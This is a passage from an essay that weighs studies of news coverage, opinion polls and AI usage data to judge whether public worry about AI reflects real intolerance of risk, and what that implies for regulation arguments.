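A warning can seem mistaken because people acted on it and prevented the disaster. Lewis credits the dismantling of nuclear arsenals with reducing the danger of a global nuclear war. Someone who warned of that war in 1980 might seem to have been wrong partly because governments took such warnings seriously. Predictions of human extinction are a special case because nobody would survive to record a correct one. The failure of every past prediction of extinction is therefore weak evidence about whether the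 next one will fail.

### AI in the news

The longest study of AI coverage, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), uses New York Times articles as a proxy for public opinion. Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate its optimism about AI and mark specific hopes and fears.

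In one newspaper, coverage of AI grew sharply from late 2009, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years studied. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of the technology more than tripled from the 1980s. A count of only those articles would have suggested that the newspaper was turning against AI, although its coverage was mostly optimistic.

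The trend in that fear rests on few examples, since readers marked loss of control only 231 times in thirty years, fewer than eight times a year on average. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear if just one of the three readers saw it. When they checked this rule on fears about military uses, the single reader was right 81 per cent of the time. They also found a similar rise on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend came from one newspaper's editors, though Reddit's users are not a representative sample of the public either. The study is best read now as a history of how the Times covered AI before chatbots, and the balance of optimism it found is a poor guide to opinion today.

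*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A program labelled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7 per cent before the launch to 44.8 per cent after it.

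The total number of articles grew far more, from 132 to 842 a month. About 50 articles a month used danger language before the launch, and 377 did after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been 317 a month after the launch. Most of the increase therefore came from greater attention to AI, and only a small part from a change in how journalists wrote about it.

Even the change in the share is partly a matter of length. From the totals in the study, the average article had about 7.5 sentences mentioning AI before the launch and 8.6 after it. More sentences give danger language more chances to appear. If each sentence had kept the same chance, independently of the others, the share of articles would have become

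1 − 0.623^(8.6 ÷ 7.5) ≈ 42%

where 0.623 is the share of articles that had no danger language before the launch. That accounts for more than half of the rise.

The rest of the study gives better evidence that the tone changed. Danger-related labels rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of all labels, a measure that longer articles don't inflate. Two people read 400 of the sentences that contained danger language. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences published before the launch and about two-thirds of those published afterwards. Many of the later sentences concerned fraud, cheating and other misuse that the chatbot had made easier. Journalists were describing new hazards, so their readers could have become more worried without becoming less tolerant of risk.

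*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) includes a null model, which most studies of AI coverage lack. Piper and Pearman used two language models to judge the tone of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and to state the lesson each article conveyed. For comparison, they did the same for 4,000 articles that their search had found but that were mainly about something else.

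| Articles with a negative tone | About AI | About other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33% | 41% |
| The other three regions | 13–15% | 15–25% |

The second column shows that North American journalists are more negative about other subjects too, and that they write about AI somewhat less negatively than about the rest. Someone who saw only the first column would miss this and conclude that they are unusually afraid of AI. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to convey a cautionary lesson about AI, but the gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same tone.

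This is fairly good evidence of a general bias towards bad news, which the argument for discounting worry requires. But the evidence concerns newspapers rather than the public, and it compares regions rather than tracking change over time. The adjustment may also remove too much. If a journalist writes a gloomy article because AI worries her, comparing it only with other gloomy articles hides part of her worry.

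Other collections show different trends. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) finds that posts on an anonymous forum for economists became more hostile to AI for several years after 2012, then more open from 2018 and more favourable still from 2022, just as news sites were printing more about its dangers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports a jump in Swedish articles about AI after ChatGPT, but most of the articles in the study made no central argument about risk. A study described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found almost no mention of risk in Chinese state-aligned media. This doesn't show that Chinese readers are unworried, since officials influence what those outlets print. Coverage elsewhere can also misrepresent readers' worries, because editors may choose frightening stories to attract readers.

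### What people say about AI and what they do

Polls measure the public's views directly instead of inferring them from what journalists write. Roser compared five American surveys that recruited people at random, leaving out online panels that anyone can join. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center.

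| Survey, 2026 | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% a middle answer |
| Quinnipiac, March | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |
| Quinnipiac, September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
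| AP-NORC, September | Is AI developing too quickly or too slowly in the United States? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about a quarter at the right pace |

The table paraphrases the questions that are not in quotation marks. The size of the positive group depends heavily on wording, and was 9 per cent when Pew offered a middle answer. Pew's trend is slightly uncertain because in 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, but a change in wording is unlikely to explain a shift in the ratio from 2:1 to more than 5:1.

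The question about human survival is easy to overinterpret because it measures how worried people are, not how large they think the risk is or how large a risk they would accept. Roser takes the combined 73 per cent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk of AI threatening humanity. Someone who puts that risk at 1 in 10,000 might still be "somewhat concerned", given what is at stake, and so might someone who puts it at 1 in 5.

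None of these polls measures risk tolerance directly. A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It found that most Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and that they were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar mix of hope and growing concern.

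Meanwhile, Americans are using AI more even as their views of it sour, according to Quinnipiac's summary of its March poll. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that more than half of the 212 members of the public surveyed in 2025 used chatbots in their free time. Of those who used AI at work, 43 per cent did so without their employer's endorsement. The sample came from mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange, so it is a weak guide to the whole population. The paper also cites OpenAI's figure that about a tenth of the world's adults had used ChatGPT by 2025.

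Businesses show the same combination. According to *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), the share of company annual reports that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025, when 45.2 per cent mentioned adopting it. A bank that starts using AI to assess loans has a new risk to tell its investors about, so the growth in risk language could result from companies' willingness to take risks.

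Widespread use of AI does not show that people's worry about it is insincere. A woman who asks a chatbot to draft a letter saves half an hour and adds almost nothing to the chance of a catastrophe, and refusing to use it would not protect her from one. She can use AI every day and want governments to slow its development without contradicting herself. Her use shows that she accepts the personal risks, such as a mistake in the letter, but it reveals very little about whether she accepts the collective ones.

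### The same test for the opposite argument

Advocates of stricter rules could draw the opposite conclusion from the same word counts. They could argue that because writing about the risks of AI has increased, the public must be demanding regulation, and governments should supply it. Fast and Horvitz say that one reason to track concern in the news is that public concerns can turn into regulation. But an increase in writing about AI's risks is weak evidence of public demand, because it can also happen when journalists cover AI more or when more companies adopt it.

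The second step has much better support, because pollsters have asked people directly. In September 2026, 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Eight in ten told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers. An argument that the public favours regulation is stronger if it cites these figures instead of word counts.

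The polls still don't settle which rules to adopt. Respondents may have taken "independent safety standards" to mean either a voluntary certificate or a licence that companies must have before releasing a model. They might answer differently if the question mentioned a drawback, such as a year's delay for new medical tools. Many of the people who want human control also want the government to promote innovation. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent trusted neither, so some supporters of regulation may doubt that their government would regulate AI well.

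A popular rule is not necessarily a good one. An advocate of regulation who rejects the claim that the public is too cautious cannot then treat public worry as proof that AI is dangerous. Supporters and opponents of regulation both need evidence about the hazard and about what a particular rule would do.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

A version of Burn-Murdoch's claim about the West's turn towards caution that stays within his evidence would be longer and less exciting:

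In Google's collection of books, words for progress and the future have become about a quarter less common since the 1960s, while words for threats, risks and worries have become several times more common. Part of the decline may come from the growing share of fiction in the collection, and much of the increase in the use of "risk" probably comes from writing about health. The counts do not show whether people now accept less danger from new technology in return for the same benefits.

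The new version keeps both of his measurements but omits the link with growth, because two long trends cannot establish it. To apply it to AI, a policymaker would also need evidence about how dangerous AI is, how much risk people would accept in return for its benefits, and what a proposed rule would cost.
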